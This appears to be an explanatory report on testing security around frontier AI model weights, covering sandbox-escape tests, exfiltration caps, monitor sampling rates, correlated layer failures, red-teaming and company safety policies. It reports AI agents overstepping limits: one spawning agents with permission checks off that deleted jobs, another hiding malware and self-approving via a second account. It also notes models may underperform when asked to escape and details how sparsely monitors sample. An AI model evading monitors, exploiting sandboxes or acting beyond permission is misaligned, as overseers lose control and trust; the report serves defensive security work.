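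Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox too. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length before an evaluation, because the evaluation may run thousands of times and each run gives the model another chance to find a weakness.

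A rate limit of 5 kilobits per second lets out at most 54 MB a day, so if every machine in the enclave sends as much as it can for 24 hours, the outside server should receive no more than that. If the limit mistakenly applies to each connection separately, a thief who opened 100 connections could take the 20 GB copy in less than four days instead of a year. The tester should also switch to the backup device halfway through the test and turn off the monitoring, because the limit is supposed to hold without monitoring.

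To check the logs, the tester takes full control of the gateway, follows a scripted list of actions, deletes the local records and cuts the power. A colleague who hasn't seen the script then tries to reconstruct the actions from the central log store.

Disabling a control can also disable its logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of what they flagged. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but for eleven months it had not noticed that the classifiers were off. The tester should therefore disable the controls one at a time and check that a record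 of each change arrives.

A drill should be unannounced and timed from the first forbidden action. Anthropic cut off the contractors with the stolen key within 90 minutes of learning about them, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A drill that began with a phone call to the response team would have measured only the 90 minutes.

The required response speed depends on the bandwidth cap. On 19 July, OpenAI first tried to stop the tests about five and a half hours after an alert. In six hours, a 5 kb/s link lets out 13.5 MB, a tiny part of any large model. A 10 Mb/s link lets out 27 GB, which is more than the whole compressed copy.

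The drill should also use the traffic that the company monitors least. Anthropic's August report gave the sampling rates of its internal monitors, which ranged from 100% in one category to 0.02% in another. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples exchanges at random at that rate, it has about a 10% chance of examining at least one exchange from an attack that takes 50, and a 63% chance if the attack takes 500. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

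Repeating every test after each change would be impractical for a company that makes dozens of changes a day. The company can instead run a short automated version before each change takes effect, which tries each known route and takes perhaps ten minutes. It can then run the full set of tests every few months and after major changes.

The instructions given to agents count as configuration too. In another case in Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

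### Three layers that fail together

Companies often defend a system by counting its layers. Suppose a thief has to get past the gateway, the restricted interface to the weights and the cap on outgoing data, and each of them fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that one administrator's password opens all three, and that a thief gets hold of it 4.5% of the time. Each layer still fails 5% of the time in total, so a tester who checks them one by one gets the same results as before. But all three now fail together about once in 22 trials, nearly as often as a single layer does. In general, the chance is

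c + (1 − c) × q³

where c is the chance that the shared password is stolen and q is the chance that a layer fails for some other reason. Even a small c does a lot of damage. If the password accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures, so that c is 0.5%, the three layers fail together about once in 196 trials, 40 times as often as independent layers.

Testers can look for shared causes of failure by assuming that an attacker already has one password, one administrator's account, one supplier's software or the login service, and counting how many layers would still hold. They then repeat this for everything else that more than one layer depends on. If all of a company's layers depend on one login service, they count as one layer in this test, even if they are separate products.

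Suppliers are easy to overlook. Irregular built all four of Anthropic's faulty test environments, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Environments from four different suppliers might also have had faults, but a single misunderstanding would have been much less likely to open all of them.

One person or agent can also control two accounts that look independent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models with their normal safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. One agent tried to hide malware in an open-source project by putting it inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. A company that requires two approvals should test whether one person or agent can supply both.

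### What automated red-teaming adds

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws. Automated red-teaming uses AI models for much of this work, so a company can try far more attacks and repeat them after every change.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system directly with people. Between 20 April and 11 September, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get past its classifiers for biological weapons. It then gave the system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months.

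This was a test of filters that read text, not of a network. The method should still carry over fairly well to software routes, because the tester can tell immediately whether an attack has worked by checking whether the data arrived outside. An automated system can't bribe an administrator or open a server cabinet, so a company still needs people to test those routes.

Outsiders can use the same tools. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Companies should want such programmes to produce results like this. But if three people could get in with a rival's model, a state presumably could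 too, and it wouldn't report the flaw.

Independent reviewers have also found problems that the companies missed. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

### What a clean result leaves unproved

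Even if every test attack fails, a later one could succeed. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. After 100 unsuccessful attempts, the rate could still be 3%. To show directly that three layers fail together no more than once in 8,000 trials, the tester would need about 24,000 unsuccessful attempts. The attempts would also have to vary, because repeating one attack shows only whether that attack works.

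A short test can easily miss rare behaviour. The UK institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of the runs a model took autonomous action against real targets on the internet. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 42% chance of missing this behaviour.

The result also applies only to attackers like those in the test. It doesn't cover a state that knows of software flaws nobody else has found, or next year's model. A model that a tester asks to escape may not try its hardest, and the tester could mistake its failure for evidence that the sandbox is secure. Anthropic admits that its own pre-release audits didn't warn of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added a hacking test that has a faulty sandbox and can't be solved within the rules.

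These checks also don't test whether encryption works. Certificates, signed code, encrypted links and encrypted drives all depend on it, so an enclave could pass all six checks and still rely on a signature method that somebody has learned to forge. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

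A test that finds a flaw is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds none. Anyone deciding whether to trust an enclave should look at how varied the attempts were, who made them, and whether the testers had found anything before, because a team that has never found a flaw may not be looking hard. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used, which makes the result more believable than a report with no findings.

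### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The policy also says that some more dangerous models would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, including models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or fully automate AI research. But Anthropic includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

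The first version of the policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may be right about the overall risk, but the weaker promise helps anyone trying to steal Anthropic's weights, whatever other companies do.

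Anthropic has still gone further than the policy requires in some areas. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would slow its staff, and it now says it plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project put physical security aside in favour of other work. Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one harmless fault so far.

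Outsiders can't easily check most of this. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers, though all full-time employees and the board can read the full text. The August risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including bandwidth limits, two-party approval and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six.

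The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its own standards instead of using RAND's levels. A model that reaches the "High" capability level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs security controls that meet a matching standard. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

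The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security around SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Outsiders can therefore compare it with RAND's benchmarks more easily than the other two, but they can't tell from a recommended level what Google has built.

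### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3, and that SL3 was well below what they would need against China.

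Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is fair, because reviewers without internal access can't run any of the six checks and might miss strong defences as easily as weak ones. But the rating fits Anthropic's own account of its security. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a company's own insiders, but Anthropic said in its August report that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. OpenAI's rating is harder to assess because OpenAI hasn't published a comparable statement of which attackers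 it expects to stop.

Reaching a higher level would be expensive. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which would let a tester imitate the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are supposed to stop.
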